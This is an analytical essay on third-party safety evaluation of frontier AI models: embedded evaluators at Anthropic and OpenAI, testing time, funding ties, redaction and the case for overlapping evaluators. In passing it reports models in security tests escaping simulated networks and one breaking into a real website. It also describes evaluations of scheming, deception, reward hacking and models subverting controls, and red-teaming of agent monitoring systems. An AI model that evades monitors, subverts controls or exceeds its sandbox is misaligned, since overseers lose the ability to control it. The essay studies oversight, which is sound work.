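Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Amodei pledged "ongoing" access, so the arrangement is meant to last longer than a test of one model.

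METR publishes its risk assessments. On 20 October it released a review of what Anthropic's August risk report said about misaligned behaviour, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. In November it published two pieces on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

SecureBio covers biology. A summary page titled *SecureBio* describes several automated tests that the organization helped develop for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. One consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, some with images. Another checks whether the model could get orders past the screening systems of companies that make DNA.

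The consulting firm Accenture has the broadest role. Its AI business, Faculty, will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic is also in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

These arrangements are mainly complementary. Only METR has an announced role in judging how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, and SecureBio is the only specialist in biology. Alignment is the most likely exception, since both METR and Accenture will work on it. They will provide redundancy if they look for the same kind of misbehaviour in the same model.

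A second opinion on the research question would have been particularly useful. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it. Another evaluator with the same access might have read that evidence differently.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work on alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the pilot focuses on the dangers that had the fewest testers for GPT-5.

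**Apollo Research** is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo plans to publish one report on training and another on evaluations, internal use of the models, and whether OpenAI could detect attempts at subversion.

**METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It is searching for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, and it sets its own priorities within agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed that METR will assess OpenAI's monitoring. METR's previous assessment of that kind took three weeks.

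**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will have six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce will publish a report on released models and intends to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

**Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. It will use its techniques to monitor and debug training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may make the models safer, but a company that helps fix a training run is not well placed to judge it independently.

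The next table lists six questions the pilot should help answer. The last column is a judgement based on the published plans.

| Question | Who has the job | Who else might find relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did training encourage subversion? | Apollo | METR, Goodfire |
| Can tough tests provoke subversion? | Apollo | Transluce |
| Have models attempted it during internal use? | Apollo | Nobody |
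| Would the reasoning behind it be detectable? | Apollo | METR |
| Did the largest training run produce misbehaviour that OpenAI missed? | METR | Goodfire |
| Do OpenAI's tests capture deception and cheating? | Transluce | METR |

None of the six questions has two outside evaluators assigned to it, but a second evaluator might come across relevant evidence on five of them. Suppose Transluce concludes that OpenAI's tests are good at catching deception, and METR then finds deception in the training run that those tests missed. Readers would have a reason to doubt Transluce's conclusion even though nobody had asked METR to check it. This accidental overlap is useful only if the two evaluators happen to study similar models and both publish enough detail.

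None of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). All four could therefore miss a worrying result that OpenAI's engineers discussed only on Slack. Von Arx also said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

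### What other developers have done

Google DeepMind used outside testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 but did not name them individually. The Future of Life Institute reports that the testers covered autonomous systems, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and effects on society. They sent questions to the model from outside, and Google's experts then rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. xAI told the institute that it had commissioned outside tests of Grok 4 but did not name the testers. The institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4.

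Because the testers are anonymous, nobody outside Google or xAI can tell whether either company had two testers examine the same danger.

Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI but is not one of the six companies in the White House accord. Google, Meta and SpaceX are in the accord, so they should soon have external auditors if they keep to its timetable.

### Whether evaluators who overlapped agreed

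It is much easier to find out whether two evaluators studied the same subject than whether they agreed. In September 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, including whether it could tell it was being tested. UK AISI varied features of the test situations to see which mattered, while Apollo looked for strategic deception and scheming.

Each evaluator sent a summary of its early findings to Anthropic, which tried to reproduce them and compared them with its own investigation. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but the developer made the comparison, whereas in French cross-review the auditors review each other's work.

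Even a visible disagreement could have been hard to interpret. The two evaluators used different methods, and they may have tested different versions of the model, since developers keep training a model until its release. If Apollo had found more deception than UK AISI, one of them might have made a mistake, or the model might have changed.

METR and Apollo Research also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists strategic deception, scheming and sabotage as its subjects. METR had examined sabotage in GPT-5, so both may have tested for it in the newer model too, but their tests and summaries were separate, so neither replicates the other.

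The clearest published disagreement is between an evaluator, METR, and a developer, Anthropic, over Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers learned about it because both examined the same claim and METR published its own answer.

### How much time evaluators get

Two evaluators can also fail together because both have too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks. The AEF-1 contract terms give a similar figure for substantially new systems. Most known testing periods have been far shorter.

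| Model and release date | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week each |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

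These figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked. It includes only tests whose length was disclosed, so they may not be typical. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and took three weeks to evaluate it. Google and xAI seem to have given testers more time. The Future of Life Institute puts the longest access at three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for Grok 4.

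A short deadline can lead an outside evaluator to decline to give a formal assessment, as happened with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research received its first version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. It expected that the experiments it needed would take a long time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Two other outside evaluators, UK AISI and CAISI, still tested the model. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the model's potential for sabotage, but did not publish its review until five weeks after the release.

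Embedding should help with this. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are several times as long as any test in the table, and Transluce's six weeks are twice as long as METR's evaluation of GPT-5. Both will also see more than a finished model. The extra time will probably help more than adding an evaluator would if each had only a week, because two hurried teams are likely to run the same quick tests and skip the same slow ones.

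### Evaluators that work for several developers

Some evaluators work with more than one developer, so counting the names in announcements overstates the number of separate evaluators in the industry. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its list of publications and its November assessment together include at least seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and safety work in 2026, and two of OpenAI's. SecureBio, Apollo, UK AISI and CAISI have also tested models from both companies.

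Having the same evaluator test several companies has some advantages. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, which METR reported in March 2026. When METR and a Redwood Research employee attacked OpenAI's monitoring system later that year, METR already knew something about how such systems fail. An evaluator that sees two companies can also notice when one is unusually careless.

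The disadvantage of sharing an evaluator is that one error can affect several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both used SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. If the test turned out to be a poor predictor of whether a model can help someone in a laboratory, both companies might misjudge their models in the same direction. If a third company added SecureBio to its evaluators, the industry would still have no additional testing method.

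The same few organisations may also run short of staff. Gyges argues that METR does not have enough people to be a meaningful check on Anthropic alone. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it can afford to grow. But if the other signatories of the accord all want experienced evaluators by 31 December, they will compete for a small number of people.

### Whether any law requires more than one evaluator

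The European code comes closest. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies that sign must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. They can skip this if they have already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The summary uses the plural "evaluators" but includes no minimum number and no requirement that two of them examine the same risk.

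American federal policy relies on the government's own testers. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified assessment of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can choose to take part by giving the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before their first release to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

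The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because no outside expert can catch the agency's mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. That would add a second checker that does not depend on developers for money, but it would also cause some delay.

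California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they involved third-party evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks, but as enacted, it does not require them to involve any.

Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to turn its accord into binding regulation. Anthropic describes the relevant pledge as one to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". A binding pledge would require companies such as Google and Meta to accept outside scrutiny, but each company could still use a different evaluator for each safety claim, so that no claim was checked by more than one.

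## Whether more evaluators loosen a developer's hold on them

Even if a law required two evaluators for every safety claim, the developer could still choose both, decide what they see and remove parts of what they write. Nobody has yet compared how often developers capture a single evaluator with how often they capture several. Contracts and reports from late 2026 show which powers developers keep, but whether a second evaluator would weaken those powers is mostly inference.

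### Choosing the evaluators

OpenAI chose its four evaluators and can also turn down individual members of their staff. Under the terms that Transluce published, everyone who works on site needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible before someone sees unreleased models, but a company could use the same power to keep out a researcher with a reputation for being difficult, and outsiders could not tell that this was the reason.

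A second evaluator does little to loosen a developer's hold if the developer chooses both. Suppose 10 organisations could evaluate Corvane's model and three of them are lenient. If somebody picked at random, a single evaluator would be lenient 30% of the time, and two would both be lenient about 7% of the time. If Corvane picks and knows which ones are lenient, it can choose only lenient evaluators unless it needs more than three.

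The companies' actual choices look better than this. Anthropic gave METR employee-like access after METR had criticised it in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests of the model.

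So a lone evaluator can disagree with a developer in public and still keep its access. This doesn't prove that METR wrote everything it would have written if it had no access to lose.

### Payment and business ties

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. A second evaluator paid by Anthropic would have the same conflict of interest, though each might have less money at stake.

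METR and Transluce take no fee for their current assessments, but both accept help from developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. METR mostly used them to analyse data. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and lends equipment and desks to Transluce's staff.

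Gyges argues that tokens are as good as cash because they are the main thing developers sell. That seems too strong for the tokens METR uses to run evaluations, which are more like an auditor's access to a company's records. But METR says developers also supply tokens for its research and engineering, and METR would miss those tokens if a developer withdrew them.

Donations also tie evaluators to developers, but less directly. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, donations from Anthropic employees made up 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue and donations from OpenAI employees made up 6%, all without conditions. Neither company gave it anything directly. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI, and the larger share came from a competitor's employees, so a suspicious reader might worry more about bias against OpenAI than about capture by it. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's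 recent funding, through a programme at the RAND Corporation, to a foundation whose main donors invest in Anthropic, but admits there is no proof that anyone meant the money to end up at METR.

Accenture has broader commercial ties to Anthropic, since it uses Anthropic's coding tool and helps other businesses deploy Anthropic's models, according to claudenews (2026), in *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*. Anthropic argues that a firm that knows how businesses use the models can evaluate them better. This is probably true, but the same firm could lose business if it reported something that frightened customers. claudenews also points out that a small nonprofit cannot match a large consultancy's staff, which is a fair reason to hire the consultancy.

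OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a press report that Mowshowitz cites. A company that turns down that much money is not desperate to please OpenAI. Still, Goodfire's owners know that OpenAI was interested, and a hostile report from Goodfire could end that interest.

A second evaluator is most useful here if its conflicts differ from the first one's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those people. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR. These ties might make METR reluctant to accuse Anthropic's researchers of carelessness, while Accenture might be reluctant to report a fault that would hurt sales. If both examined the same claim, each could report what the other was reluctant to mention. Two consultancies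 that sold services built on Anthropic's models would offer much less protection.

### Scope and access

Limited access is the problem a second evaluator is most likely to share with the first. Apollo Research complained about its access within weeks of announcing its pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* quotes its head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale warned that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding. Another specialist in deception would have the same difficulty under the same limits, a common-cause failure that adding evaluators would not fix.

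OpenAI has reasons for caution. It told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and Lama Ahmad, the head of its assurance work, said that evaluators were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Outside testing also went wrong twice that summer, as OpenAI (2026) described in August. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access, and some models went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. The institute found 19 such events, two involving an OpenAI model. At the security firm Irregular, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet, and the model broke into a real website whose address happened to match the test's fictional target.

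Every extra evaluator is another place where an accident like this can happen. If each had a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, four would have about an 8% chance of at least one. OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and handles requests for weaker safeguards. But these accidents are a much better reason to control dangerous experiments than to withhold documents from people working in the company's offices.

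Anthropic seems to have been more generous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but that METR got more than it expected. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

A second evaluator could help when a developer gives the two evaluators different access. If Corvane gives Birch a training log that it refused to give Ash on security grounds, Ash has a good argument for seeing it too. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If every evaluator did the same, readers could compare the lists. METR can already make this comparison privately, since it works inside both companies.

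### Redaction

All three of the evaluators in the table below can tell readers about redactions, but none can necessarily publish the evidence behind its conclusions.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can remove, or ask the evaluator to remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
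| What the evaluator can tell readers | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. That right is valuable, but readers of the November assessment still could not check METR's main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025. METR wrote that, because of the redactions, readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

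Anthropic argues that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster. The argument is stronger than usual in this case because METR was investigating whether AI research was speeding up dangerously, and a detailed explanation of how Anthropic sped up its research might help others do the same.

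Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all. Mowshowitz also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A legislature can demand evidence that invited evaluators cannot publish, however many of them there are.

A second evaluator would give readers another judgement of evidence they cannot see, although Anthropic would presumably redact the same details from both reports. Even the METR staff who did the assessment did not all agree on the main estimate. If a second team agreed with it, readers would have more reason to trust it, and if the team disagreed, readers would at least learn how much the estimate depended on interpretation. A second evaluator probably helps more against redaction than against the developer's other powers, provided that both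 evaluators see the full evidence and reach their conclusions separately.

A single evaluator can do a lot if it sees the unredacted documents. Anthropic's public risk report of August described a large speedup in its research from AI, but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, although Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public learned about the difference because METR had read both versions.

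Some restrictions apply no matter how many evaluators a developer has. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is a board committee, will get the complete findings. Even if OpenAI had 10 evaluators on these terms, the public would learn nothing from them about its internal models.

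### What employees can tell an evaluator

Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, and Apollo has the monitoring records, it can look for a gap and publish the finding if there is one. Without those records, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. Apollo has good reason not to publish every remark, because the engineer might be wrong or might be describing a planned repair. But OpenAI then decides whether readers hear about a problem that may embarrass it. If Apollo reports that OpenAI refused, readers learn that something is missing, but not necessarily what.

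Employees also have to be able to reach the evaluator. NPR reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to. If any other employee approaches Apollo's staff, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other people. An employee who wants to report a manager's mistake may still keep quiet, since the company would know who had talked to the evaluator.

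A second evaluator could weaken this control if it had different records. METR is to examine monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, so it might be able to confirm the engineer's story if the gap was there. That would require OpenAI to let Apollo and METR compare confidential notes, or METR to find the gap on its own. A second evaluator with the same list of approved employees and the same records as Apollo would mostly hear the same stories and be unable to publish them for the same reasons.

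### The next contract

Much of the current work is a trial for larger projects. Transluce has to write its first report while hoping for better access in next year's follow-up, and it has not yet settled the details of that follow-up with OpenAI. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, and may now have to judge models that OpenAI trained with those methods. This is a milder version of Arthur Andersen's problem at Enron, because Apollo was looking for weaknesses in the methods, not designing them.

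Gyges complains that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. A second evaluator would remain if Anthropic dropped METR, but its presence might also make Anthropic feel able to drop METR. Rating agencies faced a similar threat and loosened their standards to match more lenient rivals. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the developer can move work between evaluators without explaining why.

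Evaluators may gain more independence from having several clients than from each client having several evaluators. If Corvane is Ash's only source of models to test, losing Corvane would end Ash's work, whereas if Ash works equally with four developers, it would lose a quarter of its work. METR has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and the White House accord should bring evaluators more offers. Researchers who might later want a job at a developer also depend less on any one company, since they can apply to another if one resents them. Having several developers to turn to helps less if those developers prefer the same undemanding evaluators.

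### Who says whether to release the model

Critics of joint audits fear that each auditor will leave the work to the others. No published evidence shows that AI evaluators do this, and those at OpenAI have little opportunity to, because each has its own questions to answer. The bigger problem is that none of the embedded evaluators seems to have the job of saying whether a model should be released.

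METR comes closest, because it gives an overall view of catastrophic risk, but often only after the model is in use. Its review of Anthropic's February report came out in May, three months after Anthropic released the model. Its November review covered Anthropic's models as they stood in July. Reviews this late cannot prevent the release of the models they cover, though they can influence later releases.

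Suppose three evaluators each find a modest problem at Corvane. The first finds that training sometimes rewarded the model for working around its controls, the second that Corvane's tests miss some kinds of deception, and the third that its monitoring has gaps. Each problem might be tolerable alone, but together they mean the model may have learned to evade control and Corvane might not notice. Each evaluator could do excellent work and still leave Corvane to put the findings together, even though Corvane has the most to lose from a delay.

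It is also unclear who has to act on a finding. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This is better than relying on one contact who can ignore an email. A committee that read every evaluator's full report could also notice how the problems combined. But the terms Transluce published do not require the committee to respond. METR could state that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold, but the threshold is part of Anthropic's own policy, so Anthropic decides what to do about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on real decisions.

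### A list of testers as reassurance

A developer could truthfully announce that four respected organisations had examined its safety work, even if each had seen only part of it. Many readers would conclude that all four had found the model safe. With a single evaluator, they would be more likely to ask what it had checked and concluded. Naming more evaluators can therefore make an announcement more reassuring even when no individual claim has been tested more thoroughly. This is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured how readers react to such announcements.

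Evaluators can make it harder for OpenAI to exaggerate what they did by disclosing the limits of their work. Transluce said in its announcement that its access was not "employee-level", as Sam Altman had promised, and it will describe its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. Apollo Research calls the right to explain its limits "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. These disclosures are less useful to someone who reads only OpenAI's announcement, and the full account of Apollo's four-month pilot may not appear until well into 2027.

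### Whether companies respond to what evaluators find

An independent evaluator achieves little if the developer can ignore it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, is the most systematic study of this problem. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models and looked for public evidence that anyone had acted on the worrying ones.

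| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

That leaves 25 findings, or 14%, with a documented response. A response counted only if the company described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Governments and other policymakers did little better. The study found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings had influenced policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

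The 86% of warnings counted as getting no response would include any fault that a developer fixed quietly, or fixed while crediting its own staff. Companies also have a reason not to describe every repair, because a detailed description can help an attacker. The true response rate is therefore probably higher than 14%, perhaps much higher, but the public cannot check that, and evaluators cannot easily show that their work changed anything.

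The headline figures do not separate findings that one evaluator reported from findings that several reported independently. Researchers could compare the two using the same kind of data, after adjusting for how serious each fault was. If companies responded more often when two evaluators had found the same fault, that would be direct evidence that two evaluators are harder to ignore than one. The comparison still would not measure capture, because the data would omit findings that a captured evaluator never published.

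## What a rule requiring several evaluators would have to specify

Danish law required two auditors, but at many companies the second did little more than sign. A rule for AI could fail in the same way if it specified only the number of evaluators. Lawmakers have little existing law to copy. New York's RAISE Act makes frontier developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it does not require independent assessment, as *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* points out.

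### Which claims need two evaluators

Testing every claim twice would be expensive. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors who repeat a developer's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This works well for honest errors. If Corvane's threshold is a score of 50% and Ash measures 48%, a small error could change the verdict. But a captured evaluator might report 20%, so nobody would repeat the test. A rule could avoid this by requiring repeat tests of the most serious claims, named in advance, and of a few others chosen at random.

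A rule would have to state which claims two evaluators must both test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests some candidates. It argues that a developer cannot safely continue unless the developer is confident of four claims about subversion, such as that no model has attempted it during internal use. Apollo is now assessing these claims at OpenAI, and METR and Transluce may also find evidence that bears on some of them.

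The gravest claims would need more than a French joint audit, in which neither firm has to repeat the other's tests.

### Who picks the second evaluator

A developer that picks both evaluators can check their skills and security and start without waiting for an official, but it can also pick lenient ones. Suppose again that three of 10 possible evaluators are lenient and that Corvane knows which. If Corvane picks one and a regulator draws the other at random, the chance that both are lenient is 22%, compared with 100% if Corvane picks both and 7% if the regulator draws both.

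France leaves both choices to the company, but the Gujarat trial, which included random assignment of auditors, is a reason to take at least one of them away from the developer. The developer could still object to a randomly drawn evaluator if it gave the regulator a reason, such as a conflict of interest.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two House members released in June 2026, would have CAISI license private organisations to oversee frontier models. Licensing would keep out incompetent evaluators, but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensee unless someone else chose its evaluator.

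### Whether they work blind, and with what methods

French joint auditors assess the risks separately before they compare answers. A rule for AI could extend this to the tests by having Ash and Birch each submit its results to the regulator before seeing the other's. Neither could then shift its findings towards the other's or quietly drop an awkward result.

However, blind evaluators may disagree merely because they ran or scored their tests differently. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how much results depend on the "harness", the prompts, tools and memory that surround a model during a test. Results also depend on the token budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget for one cyberattack test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Evaluators can also score the same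 runs differently. METR's estimate of the length of task GPT-5.4 could complete, measured in human working time, fell from about 13 hours to 6 when METR excluded successes that came from cheating.

OpenAI therefore asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through its own coding agent, Codex. This makes results easier to compare, but if running a model through Codex masks an ability, everyone who stops at the baseline will miss it. A better arrangement is a shared baseline followed by separate methods. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which British, European Union and Australian government testers did roughly this. They ran the same cyberattack tests on two models, and then each changed different settings. They were studying test methods, though, and did not keep their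 results from each other.

Different methods can find different faults. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours into models and had an AI investigator look for them. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 17 of 64 attempts. When it could also read conversations generated by an auditing tool called Petri, it found the deference in 41 of 64. Chat alone did better at finding a behaviour concerning animal welfare, with 60 successes against 37. If attempts failed independently, adding a second chat-only attempt would raise the chance of finding the deference from 27% to 46%, while adding one with Petri would raise it to 74%.

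Two evaluators may also unintentionally share a method if both use AI to score results. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that a second or third AI reviewer of a scientific paper often added little to the first. A rule should at least require evaluators to disclose which models they used for scoring.

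For the same reason, a rule could give Ash and Birch separate rights to request records, so that they do not both depend on one folder that Corvane prepared. Corvane's staff would then have to answer two sets of requests, however.

### Cross-review, signatures and responsibility

Cross-review can catch a conclusion that goes further than its evidence, or a danger that neither evaluator's specialty covers. It also lets evaluators trade favours and ends their independence. One compromise is to hold the cross-review after both evaluators have submitted their results. The rule should also require a dated record of the cross-review before anyone signs, because Banque Bami's auditors finished their reviews too late.

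French joint auditors normally sign one opinion and set out their differences only when they disagree. A single opinion is easier to read and makes both firms responsible for all of it. But AI evaluators rarely give a plain pass or fail, so two evaluators could hide a disagreement in a vague sentence about risk. Requiring each evaluator to sign its own conclusion on the most serious claims would prevent this. Brundage and colleagues cite research in financial auditing which found that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings improved results.

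Publishing disagreements makes capture harder to hide, but it can reveal a weakness that attackers could use, and a developer may quote only the friendlier evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redactions to protect security, but only through a time-limited process. Under such a rule, Ash and Birch could announce their disagreement at once and publish the sensitive details after Corvane fixed the fault.

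A minimum share of the work stops the second evaluator from becoming a figurehead. France measures shares in hours and fees, but Birch could reach 40% of the hours by running easy tests while Ash handled everything dangerous. A better minimum would require each evaluator to run its own tests on every claim it signs. Beyond that minimum, the evaluators could divide the work by skill, since the evidence for an exactly equal split is weak even in accounting.

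Responsibility for a missed fault is harder to settle. Joint liability on the French model would give Birch a reason to check Ash's work, but a small nonprofit could not pay the damages from a catastrophe and might refuse the job. A more practical rule would make each evaluator answer to an oversight body for its own signed conclusions, with suspension as the main penalty. One evaluator would also need to answer for the overall verdict, or nobody would be responsible for combining the findings.

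### How to spend 24 evaluator-weeks

Suppose Corvane makes 12 safety claims, and its evaluators have a total of 24 evaluator-weeks, where one evaluator-week is one person's work for one week. (Apollo's pilot at OpenAI, with six people for four months, comes to about 100.) Three of the claims are much more serious than the rest: that the model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, cannot break into a well-defended network on its own, and does not covertly work against its developer. Testing any claim properly takes two evaluator-weeks.

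Under the first plan, four specialists take three claims each. They use all 24 weeks and test every claim once. Under the second plan, Ash and Birch both test the three most serious claims, which takes 12 weeks. They divide the other nine claims, but the remaining 12 weeks are enough for only six of them.

In this example, each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong because of a hidden fault, and a single evaluator fails to report such a fault 30% of the time. Half of that 30% comes from causes that Ash and Birch share, so both fail to report the fault about 17% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. The table shows the expected results for 100 models.

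| | Four specialists, no overlap | Two evaluators, gravest claims tested twice |
|---|---|---|
| Claims tested per model | 12 | 9 |
| Faults missed behind the gravest claims (out of 30) | 9 | 5 |
| Faults missed behind the other claims (out of 90) | 27 | 48 |
| All faults missed (out of 120) | 36 | 53 |

The overlapping plan misses more faults in total, mainly because it leaves three claims untested. It is still the better plan if a grave fault does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as one of the others. If Ash and Birch shared no causes of failure, that threshold would be only 3.3 times. An undetected ability to help make biological weapons could easily be that much worse than, say, a tendency to leak customers' addresses.

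The result depends on Ash and Birch being nearly as good as the specialists. If each would miss 48% of faults on the most serious claims instead of 30%, because each lacked expertise or relied on the other, the pair would do no better than one specialist. The overlapping plan would then reduce coverage without any benefit.

Corvane could also accept the smaller coverage but give one specialist four weeks on each of the most serious claims. This would work better than using the pair only if the extra time cut the specialist's failure rate from 30% to below 17%.

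### Scarce experts, short deadlines and secrets

To test the three most serious claims twice, Corvane has to pay a second fee and find two evaluators with expertise in biology, network security and deception. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. Conflicts of interest narrow the choice further. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in frontier companies. They would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members own them if they disclose it, because excluding everyone might leave too few auditors.

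Time is also short. Six people could finish the 24 evaluator-weeks in the 20 business days that the European code recommends, but finishing in one week would take 24 people. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat failed tests. They rely instead on public benchmarks and shared resources, so a second hurried evaluator is likely to miss the same things as the first.

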